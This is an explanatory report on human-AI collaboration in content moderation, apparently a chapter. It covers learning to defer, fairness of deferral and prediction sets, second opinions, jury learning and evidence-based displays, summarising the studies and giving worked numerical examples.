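A confidence threshold ignores how good the moderator is. If a model is unsure about posts in a dialect that moderators misread even more often, deferring those posts increases the number of errors. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed *learning to defer*, which trains a system to hand over the cases where a person is likely to do better. It works as follows:

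1. The team collects posts that have a reliable label and a decision that a moderator made without AI help.
2. It trains a classifier, which labels posts, and a router, which chooses between the classifier and the moderator.
3. During training, each post adds a penalty for the error of whichever one decided, plus a fee if that was the moderator.
4. In use, the router sends each new post to the classifier or to a moderator.

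Training minimises the sum of these penalties over all posts:

L = Σ [(1 − s) · ℓ(y, model) + s · (ℓ(y, person) + γ)]

Here s is 1 if the system defers the post and 0 if it does not, y is the correct label, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and γ is the fee for the moderator's time. If the moderator's penalty were the same for every post, the formula would reduce to the older approach, in which only the model's confidence matters.

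In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derived the best possible rule for deciding when to defer to a person, assuming that all errors are equally bad and ignoring the burden of human review. The system should defer when the person's probability of being right is at least as high as the model's probability for its most likely label. Suppose the model is 70% sure about a post. If moderators get 85% of similar posts right, the system should defer, but if they get only 60% right, the AI should decide.

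Mozannar and Sontag also explain that training the classifier and router together can help because a simple model that cannot handle every kind of post can then specialise in those that moderators find difficult. A site that buys a ready-made model usually cannot retrain it this way, but it can still train a router for it.

The fairness version by Madras and colleagues adds another penalty:

α · ½ (|difference in wrongful removal rates| + |difference in miss rates|)

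Both differences are between two groups, and α sets how much accuracy the team will give up to shrink them. The penalty applies to the final decisions, whether the model or the moderator made them, so the system can compensate for a biased moderator by deferring fewer posts from the group they treat badly.

Madras and colleagues tested this on data about criminal reoffending and patients' health, using simulated decision-makers that were accurate, highly biased or inconsistent. When the decision-maker was biased, the system deferred at different rates for the two groups to counteract the bias. The inconsistent decision-maker had 30% of its answers flipped for one subgroup, such as younger defendants, and the system deferred to it less often for that subgroup. The best combination of model and inconsistent decision-maker was more accurate than either alone. However, all the decision-makers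 were trained models, whose errors are probably more regular than a moderator's.

A later method, from *Who Should Predict?* (2023), can limit the share of cases that go to people and require equal error rates across groups. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, extended deferral to a pool of people with different strengths and biases. They tested it on offensive-language posts, with simulated experts and crowdworkers, and report that the fair versions of their method reduced the disparity between dialects.

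The reliable labels in step 1 should not simply be the moderators' own decisions. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) analyses a pool of people who are each biased against one of two groups, guessing at random about that group and judging the other perfectly. If 70% are biased against the first group and 30% against the second, accuracy starts at 65% for the first and 85% for the second. Training on the pool's own answers is not expected to narrow this gap.

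### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Learning to defer needs a lot of data about each moderator, and a team whose staff changes may never collect enough. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, avoid most of this data requirement by using a *prediction set*, a list of possible labels built to contain the right one at a stated rate. The AI decides if the set has one label, but if it has several, the post goes to the person who has been most accurate at telling those particular labels apart.

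On images of skin lesions, this method needed 840 labels per person, while the methods Bary and colleagues compared it with needed 8,000. It was more accurate than all of them with two of the three models tested, although the nine experts were simulated. In moderation, the method could send a post that could be either hate speech or harmless to someone who is good at telling the two apart. It offers less if the only labels are "keep" and "remove", because every uncertain set then contains both, and the method picks the most accurate moderator overall.

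Other new methods add a router to an existing model, but the result is not necessarily fair. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) states that its method has no explicit fairness constraint. A team using such a method would have to measure differences between groups itself.

Pesenti and colleagues question an assumption behind all these methods, that people are equally accurate whichever cases they receive. They first showed that deferral can give people a very uneven mix of cases. They trained three deferral systems on a dataset of hateful, offensive and harmless tweets, each with fewer examples of the largest class than the one before. That class's share of the deferred tweets rose from about half to about 90%.

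Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. They were also less accurate on non-smooth galaxies when most of the images were non-smooth. The researchers suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. In the uneven conditions, the longer a run had lasted, the more often people were wrong when they changed their answer.

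The participants were not moderators and received no feedback. If the effect carries over to moderators, a router that sends them mostly harmless posts could raise their wrongful removal rate. Telling moderators what mix of posts to expect may help, as Pesenti and colleagues suggest. A team should also measure its moderators' error rates again after changing the routing, since the old rates may no longer apply.

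### Letting moderators write the rules

Lai and colleagues proposed *conditional delegation*, which moderators control directly by writing rules for when to trust the model. In their version, each rule is a keyword, and the system reports a comment only if it both contains a keyword and is predicted by the model to be toxic. Reddit's AutoModerator tool, by contrast, can report every comment that contains a chosen word.

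The experiment had 240 crowdworkers, 234 of whom were included in the analysis. Half wrote rules for Wikipedia comments, the kind of text the model was trained on, and half for Reddit comments, on which it performed much worse. Within each half, one group wrote AutoModerator-style rules without the model, and three groups wrote delegation rules. One delegation group saw only the model's predictions, another also saw the words behind each prediction, and the last also saw a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often. Everyone had to write at least ten rules and could search the comments to try them out.

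The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. Delegation rules had higher precision than the model alone on both sites, but they beat the AutoModerator-style rules only on Wikipedia. The list of common words seems to have misled people on Reddit. The combined rules of those who saw it were less precise than those of people who worked without the model. Many had chosen from the list a swear word that Reddit users often write in harmless comments.

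The results are encouraging for amateurs who wrote only about ten rules each, but the study did not measure errors by group. This matters because slurs were among the most popular rules. In one Wikipedia group, 87% of participants chose the same homophobic slur. Under such a rule, moderators rely on the model even for posts in which gay people use the word among themselves, and Chance and Chang found that language models are bad at judging reclaimed slurs. Moderators could also write the opposite kind of rule, which sends every post with a reclaimed slur to a person, with no AI suggestion. Both kinds of rule need retesting whenever the model changes.

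### How routing can be unfair

A moderation system that uses a single confidence cut-off can leave 20% of one group's posts to a person and 50% of another's, and decide the rest itself. The difference between these shares, here 30 percentage points, is called the *deferral gap*.

As an invented example, suppose these shares apply to 1,000 harmless posts from each of two groups, C and D. The AI wrongly removes 1% of the group C posts it decides alone and 5% of the group D posts it decides alone. Moderators wrongly remove 10% of the harmless posts they receive from either group.

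| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the AI settles | 800 | 500 |
| Wrongful removals by the AI | 8 | 25 |
| Posts moderators decide | 200 | 500 |
| Wrongful removals by moderators | 20 | 50 |
| Wrongful removal rate | 2.8% | 7.5% |

Group D has 47 more wrongful removals than C, and moderators make 30 of those 47 even though they treat both groups alike. If moderators were more accurate than the AI, the deferral gap would instead reduce errors on D's posts. D's members would still wait longer for a decision, which matters most if the site hides posts until someone reviews them.

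A deferral gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove unfairness. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) measured how often a model that predicts students' answers deferred instead of giving a prediction. The rate was 19–22% for all genders, but it rose from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes the age difference to harder questions and does not consider it unfair. The same defence would be weaker for posts in a dialect that are hard only for the model. A team can check whether moderators who know the dialect also find those posts hard.

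*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) describes a way to choose deferrals so that each group has the same deferral rate, but equal rates are not always wise. The system of Madras and colleagues needed unequal rates to counteract a biased decision-maker. Equal rates can also require unequal resources. In the simulation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, about 1,000 moderators greatly reduced exposure to hate speech in German, while a similar result in Arabic required at least ten times as many.

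A cut-off can also widen the accuracy gap between groups among the posts that the AI settles. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied *selective prediction*, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough. As the models answered fewer cases, average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst group improved less or even got worse. In a test of reasoning about pairs of sentences, answering only half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points.

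This happens because a cut-off sends a person only the cases that the model is unsure about. If the model makes many confident mistakes about one group, those mistakes remain. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions of confidence, a stricter cut-off raises accuracy for a group if the model is right more than half the time for that group and lowers it if the model is right less than half the time. A model could well be right less than half the time on harmless posts that contain reclaimed slurs.

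One of the five datasets contained 448,000 online comments, which Jones and colleagues grouped by whether they were toxic and whether they mentioned Christianity. As the cut-off became stricter, accuracy for the worst-performing group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. The gaps between groups shrank considerably when they trained models to minimise the error of the worst-performing group. This requires group labels during training, which a site that buys its model may not be able to use. The site could instead set a separate cut-off for each group, as Madras and colleagues did, but then it must know or guess which group every new post belongs to. That is easier when groups are defined by what a post mentions than by who wrote it.

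### Whose threshold applies

Even without clear errors, the route a post takes can determine what happens to it, because the AI and the moderators may disagree about how bad a post must be before it comes down. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared decisions on ten real comments from the news site AOL, two each for violence, doxxing (publishing someone's private details), hate speech, sexual content and personal attacks. OpenWeb, which runs AOL's comment sections, had already put the comments through its AI system and professional moderators. Then 863 registered users judged the same comments without seeing those decisions.

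The AI system published seven of the ten comments while they waited for human review and held back the other three. The professionals approved five. Users would have left comments up in 66% of their 8,588 decisions. The AI and the professionals disagreed on four comments: both examples of hate speech, one of doxxing and one of sexual content. The professionals were stricter on three of these.

Users agreed with the AI 65% of the time and with the professionals 54% of the time. More than half of that difference would arise by chance, because users and the AI both left more comments up than the professionals did. The study showed volunteers only ten comments, without the surrounding conversations, so it cannot establish how strict each party is in general. It also does not show who was right, and Barnoy warns against treating the professionals as a neutral standard.

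It does show that the outcome can depend heavily on whether the AI or a moderator decides. Had the AI's first decision been final, three of the five comments that the professionals blocked would have stayed up. Thresholds like these can also lead to unequal treatment when the system defers one group's posts to moderators more often than another's. Suppose two groups write the same mix of posts, and on any set with that mix the AI removes 30% and moderators remove 50%. If the system defers 20% of the first group's posts and 50% of the second's, the first group has 34% of its posts removed and the second has 40%.

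A team should therefore compare the AI's decisions with its moderators' in each category of violation before letting the AI decide alone. Where they differ, the team needs to decide which standard its policy is meant to set and adjust the AI's cut-offs or the moderators' guidance to match. Until then, it makes sense for moderators to handle categories with frequent disagreement, such as hate speech in Barnoy's small sample.

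## Showing several possible answers

A site can show moderators several possible answers about a post instead of a single AI suggestion. The screen can list every label the model rates as plausible, add an opinion from another person or model, or show how people with different backgrounds would probably judge the post. Moderators can see from each of these designs that more than one answer is possible, but each can help more with some groups' posts than with others'.

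### How a prediction set works

Bary and colleagues used prediction sets to choose who should decide a case, but a site can also show the set to the moderator. Suppose it uses four labels: harassment, hate speech, threat and no violation. A standard method called *conformal prediction* builds the set like this:

1. The team collects *calibration posts*, which have reliable labels and played no part in training the model.
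2. It gives each post a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A high score means that the model thought the correct label unlikely.
3. It chooses α, the share of posts for which the set may leave out the correct label. It then sorts the *n* scores and takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as its threshold (the brackets mean rounding up).
4. For a new post, it scores all four labels in the same way and lists every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

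With 19 calibration posts and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose that score is 0.80, and a new post arrives with these probabilities:

| Label | Model's probability | Score | Listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.45 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Hate speech | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Threat | 0.15 | 0.85 | No |
| No violation | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |

When ranked with the 19 old scores, the score of the new post's correct label is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It is therefore within the threshold 18 times out of 20, which gives the promised 90% coverage. This holds only while new posts resemble the calibration posts, so coverage may no longer be 90% after a new slang term appears or a sudden news event occurs.

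In practice, 19 posts are too few. The 90% is an average over all the samples a team might have drawn, so the threshold from one sample of 19 could easily cover 80% or 97% of later posts. With 1,000 posts, coverage would normally stay within about two percentage points of 90%.

Coverage can also be high overall but poor for violations. If 95% of posts are harmless, a method that always showed only "no violation" would have 95% coverage and miss every violation. A team should therefore check coverage for each label.

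A set is useful only if its labels lead to different decisions. The set above leaves open which rule the post breaks, but if the site removes both harassment and hate speech, the set amounts to a single suggestion to remove the post. If the only labels are "keep" and "remove", a set with one label is a single suggestion, and a set with both only shows that the model is unsure. A site that only decides whether to remove posts could get much the same result by withholding suggestions when the model's confidence is low.

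### Sets that help some groups more than others

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether prediction sets improve decisions about different groups equally. They recruited 600 people online, 200 for each of three tasks. In the first, participants saw a photo of a person for one second and chose that person's occupation from 20 options. In the second, they read a biography and chose from ten occupations. In the third, they heard an actor speak a short phrase and chose one of eight emotions. The groups were age groups in the photo task, and women and men in the other two.

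A quarter of the participants in each task worked without AI. Another quarter saw ordinary sets, which use one threshold for everyone. Another saw sets with a separate threshold for each group, which makes coverage equal across groups, and the rest saw sets built to have a chosen average length. All the sets were designed for 90% coverage, and participants could always choose a label outside the set. Each person judged 50 items and learned the correct answer after each one.

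Cresswell and colleagues measured each group's gain as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer with the sets divided by the odds without them. They then divided the largest gain by the smallest. A result of 1 means the sets helped equally with every group, and anything higher indicates *disparate impact*, a difference between groups in how much AI help improves decisions about them.

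| Task | Type of set | Coverage gap between groups (points) | Gap in average set size (labels) | Largest ratio between groups' gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Ordinary | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photos | Equal coverage | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Photos | Chosen average length | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Ordinary | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Equal coverage | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
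| Biographies | Chosen average length | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Voices | Ordinary | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Voices | Equal coverage | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| Voices | Chosen average length | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, equal-coverage sets made the gains less equal than ordinary sets did, even though researchers had widely regarded equal coverage as the fair choice. In the photo task, equal-coverage sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for younger people and lowered them by 9% for older people, though the decrease could be due to chance.

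The likely reason is set size. If a model is less accurate for one group, the only way to raise that group's coverage is to add labels to its sets, and long sets give moderators little information. In the moderation example, suppose the model is less accurate on posts in one dialect, and reaching 90% coverage there takes a threshold of 0.92 instead of 0.80. A post in that dialect with the probabilities shown above would get all four labels, while a post in standard English with the same probabilities would get two. Moderators would therefore get the least help with the posts on which the model is least accurate.

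Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend making set sizes equal across groups, or making sets with a single label equally common. In the biography task, however, nearly equal average sizes were not enough to make the gains equal. Sets with a chosen average length differed in size by only 0.01 labels between women and men, yet they raised the odds of a correct answer by 91% for women and 42% for men (the ratio of the two odds ratios was 1.34). Equal-coverage sets, with a size gap of 0.43 labels, produced almost the same gains (91% and 44%).

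Chance may explain part of this, since only 50 people saw each type of set in each task. The researchers did not test the ratios for significance, and the ratio of the largest gain to the smallest can never be less than 1, so even a perfectly fair method would usually appear slightly unfair. Equal coverage did worse than ordinary sets in all three tasks, which is better evidence than any single ratio and makes the case against equal coverage stronger than the case for equal size. A moderation team could use a difference in set size as an early warning, but it still has to compare the moderators' wrongful removal and miss rates for each group.

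### Separate thresholds for labels instead of groups

In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied *label-clustered* prediction, which sorts labels of similar difficulty into clusters and gives each cluster its own threshold. Each cluster's threshold is the same for every group of people. A moderation team might put "harassment" and "hate speech" in one cluster because the model often confuses them, and "threat" and "no violation" in another. Unlike with equal coverage, the site does not need to know or guess which group a new post belongs to.

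Liu and colleagues proved that the difference in average set size between two groups cannot exceed the sum of three quantities. These reflect how much set size varies between labels within a cluster, between clusters, and between the two groups for posts with the same correct label. Putting all labels in one cluster can make the variation within the cluster large. Giving each label its own cluster removes that variation but can increase the variation between clusters, because rare labels have too few calibration examples for a stable threshold. In the biography and voice tasks, two clusters gave the smallest difference in set size.

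Liu and colleagues compared five methods of building prediction sets on four tasks, using language models in place of human participants. The models saw each item with a prediction set and chose an answer. Label-clustered sets and a method that limits set size directly were the fairest on average. Of the two, label-clustered sets improved accuracy more. In all four tasks, gains tended to be more equal under methods with more equal set sizes and less equal under methods with more equal coverage.

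In this comparison, only Cresswell and colleagues tested people, and they tested ordinary and equal-coverage sets but not label-clustered ones. Equal coverage was less fair with both people and language models in the three tasks that both studies used, but the size of the effect was very different. In the biography task, equal coverage raised the ratio from 1.12 to 1.33 with people but only from 1.069 to 1.081 with a language model. In the voice task, it raised the ratio from 1.01 to 1.28 with people and from 1.11 to 1.79 with a model. Label clustering is worth testing with moderators, but these results can't show how much it would help them.

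### Letting the moderator start the list

The moderator can also write the first list of labels and let the AI edit it. The AI should rarely drop a correct label, and it should add a share, chosen by the team, of the correct labels that the moderator missed. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) proves that the shortest lists meeting both requirements use one threshold to decide which of the moderator's labels to drop and another to decide which missing labels to add.

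Suppose a moderator lists "harassment" and "no violation" for the post in the first table. With a threshold of 0.95 for the moderator's own labels, both stay. With a threshold of 0.75 for other labels, the AI adds "hate speech" (0.70) but not "threat" (0.85). The resulting set keeps "no violation", which the ordinary set would have left out, and so preserves the moderator's doubt about whether the post breaks any rule.

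In tests on images, medical text and numerical predictions, these joint lists were shorter than the person's or the AI's own, included the right answer more often, or both. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to conversations in which the person and the AI take turns revising their lists. In a study with crowdworkers solving picture puzzles, changing the two requirements changed people's accuracy in predictable ways. But the conversational method adjusts its thresholds after learning the correct answer to each case, and a moderation team seldom gets one unless a user appeals or someone audits the decision.

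### Second opinions

A second opinion can come from a colleague or another model. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested both in experiments where people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI suggestion for each review, and 15 of the 20 suggestions were correct. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some also saw another crowdworker's answer.

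Second opinions made people follow the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI, people followed its wrong suggestions 12 percentage points less often, but they also rejected its correct suggestions 6.1 points more often. Because three quarters of the suggestions were correct, these changes would reduce accuracy by about 1.6 points (0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6.1). The difference in accuracy was not significant.

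If those two effects stayed the same, second opinions would improve accuracy only where the AI is right less than about 66% of the time. A model may well be more accurate than that on ordinary posts, so a second opinion on every post could add errors. Second opinions would be more useful on posts with reclaimed slurs, which Chance and Chang found that language models judge badly. A colleague from the community that reclaimed the slur could catch many of the model's mistakes.

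However, the exact break-even point is not very reliable. The median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds, but the 20 reviews had at least 280 words each, or 5,600 in total. Few participants can have read them properly, and those who didn't had little to go on except the advice. Moderators who read each post might be better at telling which opinion is right.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues presented the same second opinions as coming from either a crowdworker or another AI, and the label made no clear difference. But crowdworkers had written all the opinions, so the experiment does not show that a second model is as useful as a colleague. A real second model might repeat the first one's mistakes.

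The third experiment let 336 people ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Overall, people with this option still rejected more correct suggestions, and they did not follow significantly fewer wrong ones. But in the condition where second opinions usually agreed with the AI, the 31 people who asked at least once followed wrong suggestions 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people without the option. They also did not reject significantly more correct suggestions. This result is promising, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of very few people, who had chosen to ask.

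*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) compared advice from one, three and five AIs. The 348 participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters wanted to meet again. They answered first, then saw each AI's answer and reasons, and could change their own. Each AI was right exactly 70% of the time, but the AIs made mistakes on different cases.

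With three AIs instead of one, average accuracy on incomes rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. Accuracy on reoffending did not change significantly. Five AIs were not significantly more accurate than one on any task.

People generally followed the AIs more when the AIs all agreed. When a person's first answer about income was right and at least two of the three AIs were wrong, the person kept the right answer 60% of the time if the AIs were split, but only 21% of the time if they were unanimous. With five AIs, people were less likely to switch to the majority's answer on two of the three tasks when one AI disagreed. This did not clearly help them keep correct answers, and they also followed the majority less often when it was right. Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomly assign whether the AIs agreed, so the cases on which the AIs agreed may have differed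 from the others in other ways.

In moderation, the main risk of showing several models' answers is that all the models make the same mistake. If three models each wrongly flag 20% of harmless posts in a dialect, and their errors are independent, all three will flag the same harmless post only 0.8% of the time. If they have learned the same bias, that figure could approach 20%, and moderators will find a shared mistake harder to resist than one model's. A team should therefore check that a second model makes its mistakes on different posts before treating its agreement as evidence.

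### Asking colleagues only when they are likely to disagree

A human second opinion on every post would take too much time. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for volunteer Reddit moderators that predicts how each member of the team would judge a post. If it predicts disagreement, it recommends a panel, which decides by majority vote. Moderators cannot see how their colleagues voted until they have voted themselves, so the first vote does not anchor the others.

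Koshy and colleagues simulated a tool that chooses which comments go to a panel, using about 16,000 held-out comments from a set of 107,620, each rated for toxicity by five people. One rater made the first decision. If the tool chose a panel, a second rater voted, and a third broke any tie. When about a third of comments went to panels, final decisions matched the five raters' majority nearly as often as when every comment did. On a smaller, more realistic set, where crowdworkers applied a real rule from the forum r/ChangeMyView, achieving the same result required panels for 60% of comments. That is a heavy load for volunteers, and some of the eight moderators interviewed also worried that decisions would come too late to matter.

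Decisions can become more consistent without becoming fairer. In the simulation, the best strategy for consistency was to call a panel when the first rater's decision differed from the predicted majority. If most of a team misreads a dialect, this strategy would send the decisions of the one moderator who understands it to a panel, where the others would probably outvote that person. A panel for posts in a dialect needs members who know it, whatever vote the model predicts.

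### Showing who would disagree

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) had earlier predicted individual judgements to show how opinions divide. They used the same toxicity ratings, from 17,280 people who had also stated their gender, race, political views and other characteristics. A classifier trained on majority votes hides minority views. Jury learning instead predicts how each of these people would rate a new comment.

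The person running the system chooses the makeup of a jury, for example twelve seats split evenly between women and men. The system draws many matching juries from the annotators, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. Its verdict is the median of these averages. The screen also shows the spread of the averages, each juror's predicted vote and the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

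On a scale from 0 to 4, these predictions missed an individual's actual rating by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. For Black annotators, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that used only people's groups had an average error of 0.81, so most of the overall improvement came from learning about individuals. This is a good reason to show the spread of opinion within a group instead of a single "Black" or "female" opinion.

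Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to compose juries for an imaginary site. In the 16 juries they could analyse, non-White people's share of the seats was 2.9 times their share of the original annotators. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications, so the choice of annotators matters a good deal. The study did not test whether the new classifications were better or whether moderators decide differently after seeing the range of jurors' answers.

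How a site displays the range of answers probably matters. "Seven of twelve would call this toxic" is close to a single suggestion to remove the post. If the screen instead shows that one in six speakers of a dialect would call the post toxic, compared with five in six other people, the moderator has a reason to ask whether outsiders are misreading it.

These opinions are also predictions of how annotators who have never seen the post would judge it, and most of those annotators had rated only about 20 comments each. A moderator might easily mistake the predictions for the views of a real panel. A site cannot show how speakers of a dialect and other annotators disagree unless it recorded which annotators speak the dialect.

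### Anchoring, reading time and freedom of choice

A prediction set may weaken anchoring because it gives the moderator several answers to consider, but the studies by Cresswell and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, not how far judgements moved towards the AI's. If the most probable label is at the top, moderators may treat that label as the AI's answer. A team could test this by putting the labels in a fixed order and checking whether decisions change. Hiding votes, as Venire does, is a safer way to prevent anchoring between colleagues, but an early design of that tool showed moderators the model's prediction of their team's votes, which could anchor them just as real votes would.

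Moderators can read a few labels quickly, though they may need longer to weigh each one. Second opinions can take longer. In the first experiment by Lu and colleagues, people took significantly longer to decide when the second opinions often disagreed with the AI, but not when they usually agreed. Letting people request second opinions did not increase decision time overall, perhaps because most never did. Reading written reasons from several models takes longer still, and a full jury display gives moderators even more to inspect, so these designs suit disputed posts and appeals better than a fast queue.

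Which kind of fairness matters most also depends on whether moderators can choose a label outside the list. Suppose the list includes the right label for 95% of one group's posts but only 84% of another's. If the software accepts only listed labels, even a perfect moderator will be wrong on 5% of the first group's posts and 16% of the second's. Equal coverage is then essential, even though it affects the length of the lists. If all labels remain available, moderators can correct a list that omits the right one, so equally informative lists matter more than equal coverage.

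Sites should make labels outside the AI's list as easy to select as those on it. Requiring an extra click or an explanation for unlisted labels would discourage corrections, which would most harm groups for which the list often omits the right label. Tracking how often moderators choose unlisted labels for each group can help a team find where its lists fail, but a low rate may mean either that the lists are good or that moderators have stopped looking beyond them.

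## Showing evidence and counterarguments instead of a verdict

A site can show moderators the facts about a post that are relevant to the decision and let them decide, whereas prediction sets and second opinions still give them answers to choose from. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls this approach *evaluative AI*. The system gives evidence for and against each option and normally recommends none of them.

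Miller compares two friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what the person is considering and then gives the evidence for and against it. Most explanations of AI advice resemble Bluster's answers, because they justify the recommended option and give reasons why the others are wrong. A moderator who prefers another option learns little about whether it might be right. Miller argues that recommendations make people fixate on one option and take away their control over which options they examine.

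The proposal draws on research into expert decision-making, which finds that experts often start with a hunch and then look for evidence about it. Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The trainees who decided best settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. The most useful thing to show a moderator may therefore be the evidence against their own first impression.

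Miller's paper contains no experiment on evaluative AI. Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence is more work, which people tend to avoid. Miller recommends the approach for fairly important decisions that come up rarely enough to leave time for thought, and accepts that recommendations may suit decisions made at scale. For content moderation, this suggests using evaluative AI for appeals, disputed posts and account bans more than for the main queue.

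### A moderation screen without a verdict

Miller's example is a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three likely diagnoses out of seven, and the doctor picks one to see which features of the lesion support it and which count against it. A moderation screen could work the same way. Suppose a user writes: "A neighbour told my mum that people like us should 'go back where we came from'. Disgusting."

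1. The screen shows the post, the surrounding conversation and the site's labels in a fixed order. It dims labels that the model considers very unlikely, here "threat", and shows no probabilities.
2. The moderator picks a label to examine, such as "hate speech".
3. The screen lists what supports that label and what counts against it, and highlights the relevant words in the post.
4. The moderator can examine other labels in the same way.
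5. The moderator decides and records which evidence mattered, including anything the AI did not list, and why the alternatives were wrong.

| Label | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | The post contains a phrase that tells people of foreign origin to leave | The phrase is in quotation marks; the writer attributes it to a neighbour and condemns it; "people like us" suggests that the writer belongs to the targeted group |
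| Harassment | The post criticises a particular person | It does not name, tag or address that person |
| No violation | The writer reports an insult and objects to it | Some readers may notice only the quoted phrase |

A screen that shows evidence and counterarguments may still work as a verdict. Most moderators who see one point in favour of "hate speech" and several against it will conclude that the AI would keep the post. If the site's only options are "keep" and "remove", evidence for one is evidence against the other. The site could show equal numbers of points for each side, but weak points would then take up as much space as strong ones.

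The evidence can also reflect the model's bias. One model that Wang and Song tested classified contempt for women as personal dislike, and this screen could show the same reason as evidence against the label "hate speech".

### Evidence without a recommendation

Benk and Miller tested the idea with the word puzzles used in their study of the criterion. They asked 290 people in the UK whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, which included misleading ones. Everyone did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The researchers chose output from GPT-4 so that the AI was right 70% of the time. They randomly assigned people to work without AI or with one of four designs.

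| What people saw | Change in criterion (c) compared with no AI | p |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 | 0.002 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 | <0.001 |
| A recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 | <0.001 |
| Evidence and signs of uncertainty, with no recommendation | −0.09 | 0.137 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. Participants who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their knowledge did not affect how much evidence they needed.

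Benk and Miller conclude that evidence without a recommendation leaves people's own standards in place, but their figures support this only in part. The shift of −0.09 with evidence alone has a standard error of 0.06, so the true shift could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.21 and +0.03, a range that includes the shift caused by a bare recommendation. The paper reports no direct test of the difference between these two designs. If that difference of 0.10 also has a standard error of about 0.06, its p value is roughly 0.1. The difference between evidence alone and a recommendation with an explanation is 0.25, about four standard errors, and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that evidence alone shifts people less than an explained recommendation does, but only weak reason to think it shifts them less than a bare one.

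A lower criterion can make decisions more or less accurate, depending on how common the theme or violation is. The baseline criterion (c) in Benk and Miller's statistical model was 1.16, which is very cautious. A person with that criterion and a sensitivity (d′) of 1 would notice 25% of the themes that are present and wrongly report 5% of those that are absent. Lowering c by 0.34 would raise these figures to 37% and 9%. If half of the puzzles contained the theme, accuracy would rise from 60% to 64%. But if the person were judging posts and only 5% broke the rules, wrong decisions would rise from 8% to 12% of the total, because the extra wrongful removals would outnumber the extra violations caught. Part of the shift in c may come from people adopting the AI's answers, as in the worked example with groups A and B.

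The effect on time is clearer. People took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation. If the difference were the same in moderation, a moderator would need about 2.7 more hours to review 500 posts.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) obtained a more favourable result with a system that showed the evidence for and against whichever hypothesis a person was considering. People made more accurate decisions with it than with recommendations or explanations alone, and they relied on the AI less. They were also slightly more likely to reject the AI's help when it would have been useful. The two studies share an author but found different effects on accuracy, so the benefit probably depends on the task and how informative the evidence is.

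### When the explanation is wrong

In an early test of AI explanations for moderation, *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) found that a good explanation can help a moderator recognise a subtle insult, while a bad one can hide it. In the test, 454 crowdworkers judged 30 posts: ten easy ones, ten that were subtly toxic and ten that looked toxic but were harmless. For toxic posts, the explanation named the group under attack and stated the stereotype that the post implied. For harmless posts, it gave a reason the post was harmless, such as that it contained swearing but no prejudice.

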